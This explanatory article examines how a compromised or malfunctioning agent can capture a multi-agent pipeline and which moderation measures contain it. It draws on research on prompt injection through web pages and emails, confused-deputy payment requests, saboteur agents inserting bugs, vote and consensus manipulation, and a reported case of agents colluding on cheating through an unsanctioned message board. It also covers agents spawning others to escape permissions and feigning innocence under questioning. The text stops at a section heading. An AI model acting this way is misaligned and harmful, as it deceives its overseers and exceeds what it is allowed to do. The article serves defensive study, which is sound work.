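# Containing a compromised agent in a multi-agent pipeline: lessons from online community moderation

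## Agent pipelines and the tools of community moderation

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that pass work to one another, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Typical jobs are reviewing software, sorting security alerts and gathering research. One participant that feeds the others bad material can spoil the joint result. Online communities have dealt with this problem for decades. Forums, wikis and chat rooms let strangers contribute, and some of those strangers set out to do damage. Moderators have developed many responses, from telling everyone to ignore a troll to locking an account. Whether those responses still work when the disruptive member is a program, and the moderator often is too, depends on how each response limits harm.

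### The parts of a pipeline

An agent is a language model that takes actions to complete a task, such as sending messages, running searches, editing files and calling other programs.

Suppose a firm wants the payroll calculator on its website to be updated automatically when tax law changes. Four agents share the job. A researcher reads government pages and writes down the new rates. A coder reads those notes and changes the program. A reviewer tests the changed program and either approves it or returns it with comments. A publisher puts the approved version on the website. An orchestrator, the program or lead agent that assigns work, routes messages and grants permissions, oversees all four. It starts the researcher each month, tells the coder when the notes are ready, and gives only the publisher the website password. The notes, the source files and the list of open tasks make up the pipeline's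 shared state, meaning the files, databases, memories or message boards that several agents read and write.

The payroll pipeline is a multi-agent system even if all four agents are the same language model under different instructions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by interaction rather than by the number of models. There must be at least two participants that can be addressed separately, and what one produces must be able to influence the other through a message, an entry in shared state, a joint decision or a delegated task. In the payroll pipeline, the notes travel through shared state, the reviewer's comments are messages, and the publisher acts with authority that no other agent holds. A single agent that plans, drafts and checks its own work in three steps does not qualify.

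Pipelines differ in how much the orchestrator does. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes five arrangements and recommends that most teams start with an orchestrator and subagents. In that arrangement, a lead agent plans the work, hands out bounded subtasks and combines the results. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), returns a short result and terminates. Agent teams keep their workers running across many assignments, so the workers build up knowledge of their part of the job. Some pipelines have a verifier that sends work back until it passes, as the payroll reviewer does, and others have a router that delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. A pure shared-state design has no coordinator, and agents act on what they find in a common store.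 Working systems often combine these arrangements.

The choice of arrangement largely determines where a moderator could intervene. If every message passes through an orchestrator, the orchestrator can hold one back, much as a forum administrator can. But the system then depends on a single agent. Anthropic warns that details get lost as they pass through the orchestrator, and that everything halts if it fails. A shared-state system keeps running when any one agent stops, but nothing blocks a bad entry before other agents read it.

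### Compromised and malfunctioning agents

Suppose the calculator starts using a wrong tax rate because the researcher misread a table or made the figure up. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", producing false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. In either case, the researcher is a malfunctioning agent, meaning that it does harm through error, without hostile intent.

Worse, an attacker may have planted text on a page that the researcher read, and the researcher's notes may now be steering the coder towards something the attacker wants. The researcher would then be a compromised agent, one that serves an attacker's aim instead of the system's. Yang and colleagues call an attacker who controls a participant a "member adversary". They distinguish this attacker from an outsider who controls only web pages or services, a user who abuses ordinary access, and someone who controls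 shared machinery such as the orchestrator or the store. An attacker who controls the orchestrator, which acts as the moderator, also controls the members.

The damage from a fault and from an attack can look the same at first, but the two respond differently to countermeasures. Repairing a faulty agent ends the problem and punishing it achieves nothing, whereas an attacker who meets an obstacle looks for a way around it.

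*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, applies this distinction to sanctions. Scattered format errors, duplicate submissions and random votes suggest a software fault, so the agent temporarily loses influence without a mark against its record. Systematic bias suggests hostility and leads to penalties. The idea is sensible, but Johnson's simulation of 100 agents did not test the sanctions. Johnson also acknowledges that an agent can follow every procedure and still submit a hallucinated fact, perhaps with an invented source, in which case rules about conduct give no grounds for stopping it.

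### What moderators do

In June 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* imitated Wikipedia by publishing an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could rewrite. Readers fought over which side it should take, vandals filled it with pornography, and the newspaper took it down in less than 48 hours. Wikipedia, which was just as open, became one of the most visited websites in the world. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, Grimmelmann (2015) attributes the difference to moderation, meaning the governance mechanisms that structure participation to help people cooperate and to limit abuse.

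Grimmelmann, a legal scholar, sorts moderation techniques into four "verbs". Excluding keeps unwanted people out. Pricing requires people to spend money or time to take part; even a one-off registration fee of five dollars puts off casual troublemakers. Organising changes what reaches readers by deleting, editing, labelling, combining or filtering content. Norm-setting teaches members what the community expects, so that less trouble arises. Moderators can apply any of these by hand or with software, openly or secretly, before or after the fact, and centrally or through many people acting separately. An email spam filter, for instance, organises automatically, secretly, after the fact and in a decentralised way.

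The choice between people and software matters a good deal for pipelines. Grimmelmann describes software as expensive to set up but very cheap per decision, rigid in following rules, and best with hard facts such as how many messages a member has sent. He also warns that it can fail all at once and can be hacked. He wrote this before language models could judge the tone or relevance of a post, so the contrast with human judgement is now less sharp. The warning about failing all at once still applies, because an orchestrator with a mistaken rule will apply it to every agent it supervises.

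Robert Kraut and Paul Resnick's book *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012) starts instead from the moderator's goals. Its chapter on regulating behaviour makes 33 "design claims". A course handout, *OC Kraut Design Claims*, lists them under three headings: limiting the effects of bad behaviour, coercing compliance and encouraging voluntary compliance. Reagle's teaching slides, *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, pair many of the claims with working examples. Wikipedia advises its editors not to feed trolls. Reddit caps how often people may post, and it has used "shadowbans", which hide a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user.

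Between them the two schemes cover dozens of techniques, but four kinds of measure have a plain counterpart in a pipeline:

- Ignoring means that other members do not respond to a participant, or give its contributions less weight.
- Sanctioning means imposing a penalty for misconduct, from a warning through a suspension to a ban.
- Rate-limiting puts a cap on how many actions a participant may take in a given time.
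- Quarantining separates a participant or its output from the others while somebody examines it, and the moderator can reverse it.

This list omits norm-setting because its nearest equivalents for an agent, training and written instructions, come before the pipeline runs, and an agent under an attacker's influence has already departed from them. Reversion tools, such as Wikipedia's button for undoing an editor's changes, repair damage that the four measures did not stop, so they work alongside all of them.

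### Deterrence and containment

A moderation measure can limit harm through deterrence or containment. Deterrence makes the offender choose to behave differently. Containment restricts what the offender can reach, so it reduces the damage even if the offender ignores it. Withdrawing the publisher's website password is containment, whereas a warning is deterrence because it works only if the offender heeds it.

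Moderators of human communities rarely need to choose between containment and deterrence, because a ban, their strongest measure, can do both. It shuts one member out and gives the rest a reason to behave. Grimmelmann observes that the threat of exclusion works only on members who have invested enough in their identity within the community to mind losing it. Kraut and Resnick, as cited by Reagle, say that a ban limits continuing damage only if the offender cannot easily use another account or the ban is disguised. Either condition can fail while the other holds, so a ban may achieve only one of its two effects.

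Writing about AI agents often uses the word "sanction" for both punishment and containment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts human penalties to agents in three forms: lower scores, which reduce an agent's chance of selection for valuable work; restricted capabilities, such as the loss of a communication channel, a tool or access to shared memory; and restricted participation in the network. The paper presents these as penalties that should outweigh the gains from colluding. But much of this punishment is really containment, because an agent that has lost access to shared memory cannot write to it, whether or not it treats the loss as a penalty.

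Johnson distinguishes deterrence from containment. Escalating penalties deter attentive operators (the people or firms that run the agents) and agents that remember the penalties. For agents without memory and operators who do not respond, the same penalties serve as containment. A person may fix or withdraw an agent to avoid a ban, even if the ban means nothing to the agent itself. Deterring operators is of little use, however, against an attacker who has hijacked somebody else's agent.

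Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared the two approaches by experiment. They rebuilt a simulated town in which agents can talk, work and vote, and can also punch, steal and burn down buildings. They ran every agent on Grok, the model whose town had been the most violent in the original simulation. In some runs, a rule blocked criminal actions before they took effect. In others, the crimes went through, and agents could report the culprit for punishment. Every run with the strict blocking rule ended with no crimes, and the system blocked 341 attempts across 18 runs. The rule contained the harm even though the agents kept attempting crimes. Punishment did not change the conduct of the punished agents.

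The result comes from a single model and a town with one dominant offender, whose instructions had pushed it towards crime. Two of the three researchers also designed the protocol that did the blocking, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The rule worked because a program can recognise a punch or a theft from the form of the action, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues say it could not judge whether a permitted message misleads the agents who read it. This limit matters more in practice, because the harm in the payroll pipeline is likely to come from a sentence in the researcher agent's notes, which such a rule would let through. The rule could still stop that agent from publishing anything directly.

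The four measures divide as follows.

| Measure | In the payroll pipeline | Deterrence | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The coder and reviewer disregard the researcher's notes or give them less weight | Only if the offender wants a response | Yes, as far as every reader does it |
| Sanctioning | The orchestrator warns the researcher, suspends its permissions or removes it | Yes, usually the main purpose | None from a warning; real from a suspension or ban while it holds |
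| Rate-limiting | The researcher may file only so many notes an hour | Slight, by making misconduct slower | Partial: harm accumulates more slowly |
| Quarantining | The researcher's notes wait in a separate file until someone has checked them | Little | Yes, the main purpose |

### How agents differ from human members

The evidence on moderation comes mostly from people, who already show considerable restraint. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) note that norms, reputation and law give humans reasons to hold back, though imperfect ones, and argue that agents have no such "social fabric" yet. Four more specific differences between people and agents affect which measures to choose.

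Agents may not remember a penalty, because many keep nothing from one interaction to the next. New identities are easy to create, since an operator can replace a banned agent with another and some systems let agents create more agents. Copies of one model make similar mistakes, so three reviewers built on the same model may all approve the same error. Agents also act so quickly that a false claim can pass through several of them, each citing the previous one, before a person reads it.

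## How one agent can take over a pipeline

An agent captures a pipeline when its control over what the group believes, decides or does extends beyond its assigned role. The payroll researcher cannot change the program or publish anything, but if nobody checks its notes against the law, it decides which rates appear on the website.

An agent can gain this influence by sending messages that other agents believe, leaving false entries in shared state, getting a more powerful agent to act for it, or swaying a joint decision. An attack may use several of these in turn.

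### From the attacker's position to the harm

Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path with three parts. It begins at the adversary's position, such as outside the system or inside a member agent. It then crosses one or more "interaction interfaces", where something passes between agents or into the system: the admission of inputs and members, messages, shared state, transfers of authority, joint decisions, and the monitoring layer. The path ends in a system-level risk. They list seven kinds, including influence that spreads beyond the agent where it entered, agents that lose their independence, a corrupted group decision, and an instruction that gains powers nobody intended.

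Suppose an attacker outside the pipeline plants a false tax rate on a web page. The researcher agent reads the page and saves the rate to shared state with its notes, and the publisher agent then uses its password to publish it. Every step looks proper on its own because each agent is only doing its job, so only someone who follows the whole path can see the fault.

A single agent can cause a failure that appears in a pipeline. The researcher agent, for example, might have copied the wrong rate even if it had worked alone. To find out whether interaction contributed, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents and running the attack again. If the harm is unchanged, the pipeline inherited it from one agent. If the harm is rarer or milder, interaction amplified it, and if it vanishes, the combination of agents produced it. Collusion and vote-rigging require a group,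 so to test them an experimenter has to keep the group and vary how its members connect.

Few studies test whether a pipeline makes an attack worse. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also target a single agent, and only six of them ran the single-agent version. Of 36 evaluations of attacks with no single-agent version, 12 varied the relation between agents that was under study. Much of the literature therefore shows that an attack works in a pipeline, but not that the pipeline increased the harm. This matters to a moderator because restricting contact between agents does little about harm that one agent would have caused anyway.

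### Messages that other agents believe

Most experiments on persuasion use multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. In an early example, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), an adversary joined the debate and drafted several arguments for the same wrong answer to find the most persuasive one.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one adversarial agent could lower a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The agent relied on coherent, confident and misleading arguments rather than a technical trick. It could become more convincing by using two standard ways of improving a model's output: drafting several answers and keeping the best, and looking up documents, even poor ones. Adding agents, rounds of debate or simple defensive instructions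 did not reliably help.

Groups of models can also abandon a correct answer with no adversary present. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) observed models switching from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' reasoning, even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The models tended to accept flawed arguments they should have challenged.

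*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a milder effect in debates where some agents held false information but were not trying to deceive anyone. On one set of questions, a single misinformed agent caused 25–28% of the loss that three caused, whereas a single correctly informed agent brought 48–81% of the gain from three. The gap was smaller on another set, and one model showed no gap there. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The misinformed agent did damage because it dissented more often and because of its place in the speaking order. Over several turns, the groups converged without drifting towards the wrong answer.

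These results are compatible with those of Kraidia and colleagues, whose adversary was trying to win the argument. The results suggest that an honest mistake spreads less easily than sabotage, but the set-ups differ too much to compare the numbers directly.

How easily an agent gives way also depends on the model. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

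Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether models could detect a lying colleague without being warned that any source might be unreliable. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Its only information came from four scouts, whose reports overlapped enough that a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. One scout lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better, so the results from older debates probably overstate how easily today's strongest agents are deceived. Those results may still apply to the small, cheap models that many pipelines use for routine steps.

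### Whether a later agent can repair the error

A false message does less harm if a later agent has both the chance and the authority to correct it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six systems running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The work first appeared in 2024 and its models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by altering its messages on the way to other agents. The systems then wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

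Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent received answers from agents that also talked to each other. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talked as equals, and by 23.7% in linear ones, where work passed one way down a chain. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which saw several versions of an answer and could discard the bad one. Performance fell by 22.6% in code generation but only 4.7% in translation, since one wrong line can break a program while a slightly worse word rarely ruins a sentence.

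They also tried two remedies: telling every agent to question what it received (the "Challenger") and adding an agent that reviewed and corrected messages (the "Inspector"). Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems. Some systems did better with deliberate errors than without them, by as much as 12.1% in one debate system that judged texts.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that firms should avoid chains of agents. The researchers built a chain that planned, wrote and checked software, and told the engineer agent to insert subtle bugs. They ran the test on 164 short programming problems and repeated it with models of different sizes, using the same model for every agent in a run.

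| Model and final stage | Solved with honest engineer | Solved with malicious engineer | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters, no repair | 23.2% | 23.2% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters, no repair | 97.6% | 43.9% | 53.7 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters, review and repair | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, no repair | 84.2% | 60.4% | 23.8 |
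| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, review and repair | 83.5% | 81.1% | 2.4 |

The smallest model wrote such poor code that sabotage made no difference. The large model was capable enough to carry out the sabotage, and also to undo it when a separate "Fixer" at the end of the chain received the reviewer's report and could edit the code. Without the Fixer, the chain was fragile because no downstream agent could change the code.

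A malicious engineer working alone would presumably have written the same bugs, so by Yang and colleagues' test, most of the 53.7 points is inherited harm that the chain failed to stop. With the Fixer in place, interaction made the system safer. The payroll pipeline lacks this protection because its reviewer sends comments back to the coder, so a compromised coder would be responsible for fixing its own code.

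McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. Only the engineer was malicious, and it did not adapt to the reviewer's reports. The exercises were short, and bugs would be harder to find in a large program. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters. The Fixer also edited the code last, so an attacker who controlled it could undo everything the earlier agents got right.

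### False entries in shared state

An entry in shared state can reach every agent that opens the file, including agents that start work weeks later, whereas a message reaches its recipients once. Yang and colleagues note that such influence can outlast the interaction that created it, and even the removal of the agent responsible. A wrong tax rate in the payroll notes might mislead the coder today and become the researcher's own reference point next month.

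A shared store also lets one agent reach far more agents than its role provides for. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent opened an unsanctioned message board during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents posted on it within hours and about 1,200 used it within days. It also reports that one agent orchestrated a significant share of their joint work on cheating.

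Whether a fault dies out or takes over can be estimated with a quantity from epidemiology, the reproduction number R. This is the average number of other agents to which one faulty agent passes the fault:

R = contacts per unit time × chance of passing the fault on at each contact × time active

Suppose four agents an hour read a bad note, one in four adopts it and repeats it in its own notes, and each affected agent stays in service for three hours. R is then 4 × 0.25 × 3 = 3. The first agent affects three others, those three affect nine, and those nine affect 27. If the orchestrator removes each affected agent after half an hour, R falls to 0.5. Each round is then on average half the size of the previous one, and the expected total is two agents, including the first.

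When R is below 1, the expected total number of affected agents is 1 ÷ (1 − R), or five at R = 0.8 and ten at R = 0.9. When R is above 1, the fault can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to affect or somebody intervenes. R is the product of the three factors, so halving any one of them halves R. A rate limit reduces contacts, readers who discount a source reduce the chance of adoption, and quarantine shortens the time active. These measures can bring R below 1 without working perfectly.

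*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same condition to agents that drift into unauthorised behaviour. It combines contact rate and time active into one quantity, the number of handoffs an agent makes before removal. It warns against taking R from a benchmark, because repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure all shift the threshold. Operators therefore have to estimate R for their own system. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a reproduction number for false claims that agents make up, so the idea covers malfunctioning agents as well as compromised ones.

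Slow clean-up can push R very high. *AgentWorm* (2026) modelled a self-spreading attack among agents with five contacts per cycle. Operators cleaned 5% of affected agents each cycle, and cleaned agents could be affected again. R was between 21 and 32, which implies that around 95% of agents would be affected at any one time. If operators cleaned half of affected agents each cycle, the same formula would give an R of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, still above 1. The model assumes that all agents are equally well connected, which is rarely true of real pipelines.

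Averages can also mislead, because a minority of agents can cause most of the infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced who infected whom in a simulated population of agents. Among those infected early enough to have time to spread the attack, 43% infected nobody, while the top fifth caused 62% of the infections. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly. A moderator who finds the largest spreaders early will prevent many more infections than one who removes agents at random.

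Different kinds of agent can keep a fault spreading between them even when neither kind could alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented figures. Each compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents on average, and each compromised agent of a more isolated kind compromises 0.45 others of its own kind. Both numbers are below 1, so the fault would die out in either group alone. But if each compromised agent also compromises 0.4 agents of the other kind, the combined reproduction number is about 1.03, and the fault grows. An operator who checks each group separately would miss this growth.

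### Authority borrowed from another agent

A compromised agent with few permissions can do serious harm if an agent with more permissions acts on its request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program uses its legitimate authority for a requester who lacks that authority, because it cannot determine which of its permissions apply to the request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An outsider has planted a request for payment in one of the messages. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service accepts the request because the finance agent holds a valid credential. No one has stolen a password, and the service has no way to trace the request to the email.

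Older computer systems had confused deputies too, but agents make the problem harder to contain. A rule can check the explicit commands a conventional program receives, but an agent receives the hostile request as ordinary text among the documents it has to read. Whether it complies depends on the wording and partly on chance. People, operators and agents also share responsibility along a chain, and any of them may fail to pass on a restriction.

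The damage then depends on what the last agent in the chain is allowed to do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a compromised sub-agent with overly broad permissions as a separate threat because it can do harm well beyond its task. If the payroll publisher's password gives access to the firm's whole website and not only the calculator page, a false note in the researcher's file could lead to changes anywhere on the site. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches another agent to take the forbidden action. It also warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped, so removing the agent that started the trouble does not stop them.

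An attacker can also manipulate the data agents use to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) studied attacks of this kind, which make the whole system take a harmful action after it encounters a web page or file during ordinary work. These attacks succeeded even where planted instructions had failed against the same models and frameworks. An owner who had tested each agent separately would have been falsely confident that the system was safe.

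### Influence over a vote

Asking several agents and taking the majority answer is an obvious protection against one bad agent. Suppose the payroll firm employs five reviewers, each of which judges a program correctly 80% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three are right:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
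- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which reviewers are correct. The total is 0.942, so a group of five mediocre reviewers is right 94.2% of the time.

If one of the five reviewers always votes wrong, the group is right only when at least three of the other four are right. The chance of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 81.9%, barely better than a single honest reviewer's 80%. If the compromised reviewer also persuades one colleague, all three of the others must be right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. If it persuades two, the group is always wrong because the remaining two can't form a majority.

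The compromised agent's own vote lowers the group's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and persuading one colleague lowers it by another 31, so it is worth collecting the votes before the reviewers see one another's reasoning. Adding two honest reviewers would raise accuracy from 81.9% to 90.1% if the compromised agent persuaded no one, but the group of seven would be right only 73.7% of the time if it persuaded one colleague.

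Requiring more votes for approval makes it harder for a saboteur to pass faulty programs but easier for it to block good ones. Under majority rule, a saboteur that always approves gets a faulty program through 18.1% of the time. Requiring four votes out of five reduces this to 2.7%. But if the saboteur always rejects, the stricter rule lets good programs pass only 41.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% under majority rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines this trade-off using votes from 28 models on four tasks. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm and on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which can differ between good cases and bad ones.

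### When the voters make the same mistakes

The 94.2% figure assumes that agents err independently, as voters do in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem states that if each voter is better than chance and errs independently, a larger group is more often right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. Agents that share a model, instructions or sources break this assumption. In an extreme case that Anthropic saw, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave a branch of their code the same name.

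*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, represents shared errors by letting some questions be easy for every voter and others hard for every voter. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that all voters are right or wrong together. The paper proves that the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily as the correlation rises, until the group is no better than one member. Applying its model to the five reviewers gives these figures:

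| Reviewers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 94.2% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| One always wrong | 81.9% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| One always wrong, one persuaded | 51.2% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit of voting is lost by the middle column. In the bottom row, honest reviewers that vote alike can outvote a saboteur and its recruit, but this assumes that the saboteur persuades only one reviewer. If the reviewers are copies of one model, an argument that works on one will probably work on the rest, and two recruits are enough to make the group wrong every time.

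The effective number of independent voters in a panel of n is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), so five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three voters had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges carried the information of about 2.2 independent votes, and no weighting of the nine could raise that to three.

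Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

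Discussion makes agents more dependent on one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were worth only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate sometimes improved or preserved accuracy, but it consistently raised the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. An orchestrator that treats unanimity as a sign of safety would accept those answers.

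### Consensus and the power of a minority

Many groups of agents talk until they agree, without a formal vote. An insider can exploit this by blocking agreement or steering it.

In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how one agent can block consensus. Three honest agents, all running the older GPT-4o, started at random points on a line numbered 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at the same point. The attacker, a fourth agent, tried to keep them apart while appearing cooperative. When the fourth agent was harmless, the group reached consensus in 95% of runs. This fell to 86% when the fourth agent had malicious instructions, and to 83% when it had been trained by trial and error against a learned model of the others' behaviour.

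These effects were modest and varied with the personalities the experimenters had assigned to the honest agents. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, consensus rose from 82% to 92% under the instructed insider and to 96% under the trained one. Each combination had only 50 runs, so chance may account for some of the variation. The insider's means of influence were also limited, because a position on a line cannot convey false evidence.

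Anthropic's "hidden profile" experiment shows how a group can make the wrong choice without any agent lying. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents made the other clearly better. To choose correctly, an agent had to recognise that its private information was decisive, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time. Testing a single agent removes the relation between the agents, as Yang and colleagues recommend, and the result indicates that the groups' errors came from the interaction.

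An attacker could exploit this by placing misleading evidence where every agent will read it and letting the group overrule any agent that knows better. Agents need to be more suspicious of a lone source to guard against the lying scout, but more willing to listen to one in the hidden profile case. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

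Some choices, such as file names and date formats, are matters of convention. Researchers study these with the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same word. Once a population has settled on a word, the experimenter adds "committed" agents that always use a different one, and measures what share of the population they must make up to get everyone else to switch. In one well-known experiment with people, the share was 25%. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found shares from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. The models in that study are now old, but later work has found similar variation.

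The threshold for taking over a group depends as much on the two competing conventions as on the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair of conventions among DeepSeek agents where a committed 3% could move the population one way, while moving it back took more than 63%. An attacker can sometimes avoid a high threshold by first shifting the group to a third convention and then to the target. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention needed a smaller total of committed agents than the direct route, but a group that withstands a direct challenge may still be vulnerable to an indirect one.

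In those experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of 10,000 agents on networks where some members had many more contacts than others. They took the agents' behaviour from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% when those agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they held the best-connected positions.

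A small pipeline has far fewer agents than a population of 10,000, and thresholds in small groups vary a good deal from run to run. But one agent in a team of five is already 20% of the group, and an orchestrator that exchanges messages with every worker has the best-connected position. Passaro and colleagues point out that such an attack requires only a well-placed agent that never changes its opinion, with no hacked agent or malicious message. A filter that inspects message content would therefore have nothing to block.

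## Finding the agent at fault and deciding who may act against it

Ignoring, sanctioning, rate-limiting or quarantining an agent requires knowing which agent is at fault, and in a pipeline that can be hard to determine. The agent that publishes a wrong tax rate may only have copied it from another agent, and a compromised agent's messages may look like other agents' messages. A detector can miss a bad agent, or it can produce a false positive by treating an innocent participant or a harmless message as harmful. False positives do more harm as the penalty gets heavier, so the accuracy of detection affects who should have the power to act.

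### Checking what an agent produces

The most dependable check compares an agent's output with something the agent cannot influence. An accountant could work out the correct tax on twenty sample salaries, and the payroll firm could run the calculator on them after every update. This would expose a wrong rate whether the researcher misread a table, made up a figure or followed an attacker's instructions. However, the check covers only the sample salaries and doesn't identify which agent caused the error.

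Much of what agents send each other, such as summaries and recommendations, can't be checked against a known correct answer, so another language model often has to judge it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Go Rogue* that these judgements are becoming less reliable, because newer attacks copy the format and style of harmless messages and differ only in their hidden intent and misinformation.

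### Questioning a suspect

A moderator that cannot tell an agent's aim from a message can question the agent. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Bot-Mod, a system that does this. They tested it on synthetic data modelled on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. GPT-5 wrote the test agents' instructions, some of which included a hidden aim, such as advertising a product or getting other agents to reveal passwords. Small language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played the agents, and one of these models also served as the moderator.

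Bot-Mod asks up to three questions. It asks how the agent came to write its post, because a deceiver may not have prepared an answer, and it asks for details that somebody could check. It also states a confident guess about the agent's aim and leaves the agent to correct it.

The moderator considers five aims the agent might have, one innocent and four malicious, and calculates how probable the exact words of the agent's answers would be under each. It then shifts weight toward the aims that make those words more likely. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the malicious aims end up with at least half the total weight.

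The table compares Bot-Mod with two simpler methods that use the same moderator model. The figures for reading alone are derived from the scores that Al-Lawati and colleagues report.

| Method | Familiar communities: bad agents caught | Familiar: good agents wrongly flagged | New communities: bad agents caught | New: good agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the message only | 50% | 6% | 54% | 9% |
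| Model also reads the answers and judges them | 64% | 14% | 70% | 15% |
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9% | 58% | 7% |

In communities new to Bot-Mod, the ordinary judge caught more bad agents than Bot-Mod did but wrongly accused twice as many good ones. When the researchers told malicious agents to behave innocently if a moderator questioned them, the share that the judge caught fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. The share that Bot-Mod caught rose slightly, because an agent that suddenly protests its innocence doesn't talk like a genuine participant.

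Bot-Mod had the most trouble with agents that were trying to extract information from others, which may be the most dangerous kind in a pipeline that contains many passwords. It made about 18 calls to the moderator model per case, so questioning every agent about every message would be expensive. A stronger model might lie better than the small ones tested, and a stronger moderator might catch more lies. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

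### Watching the traffic between agents

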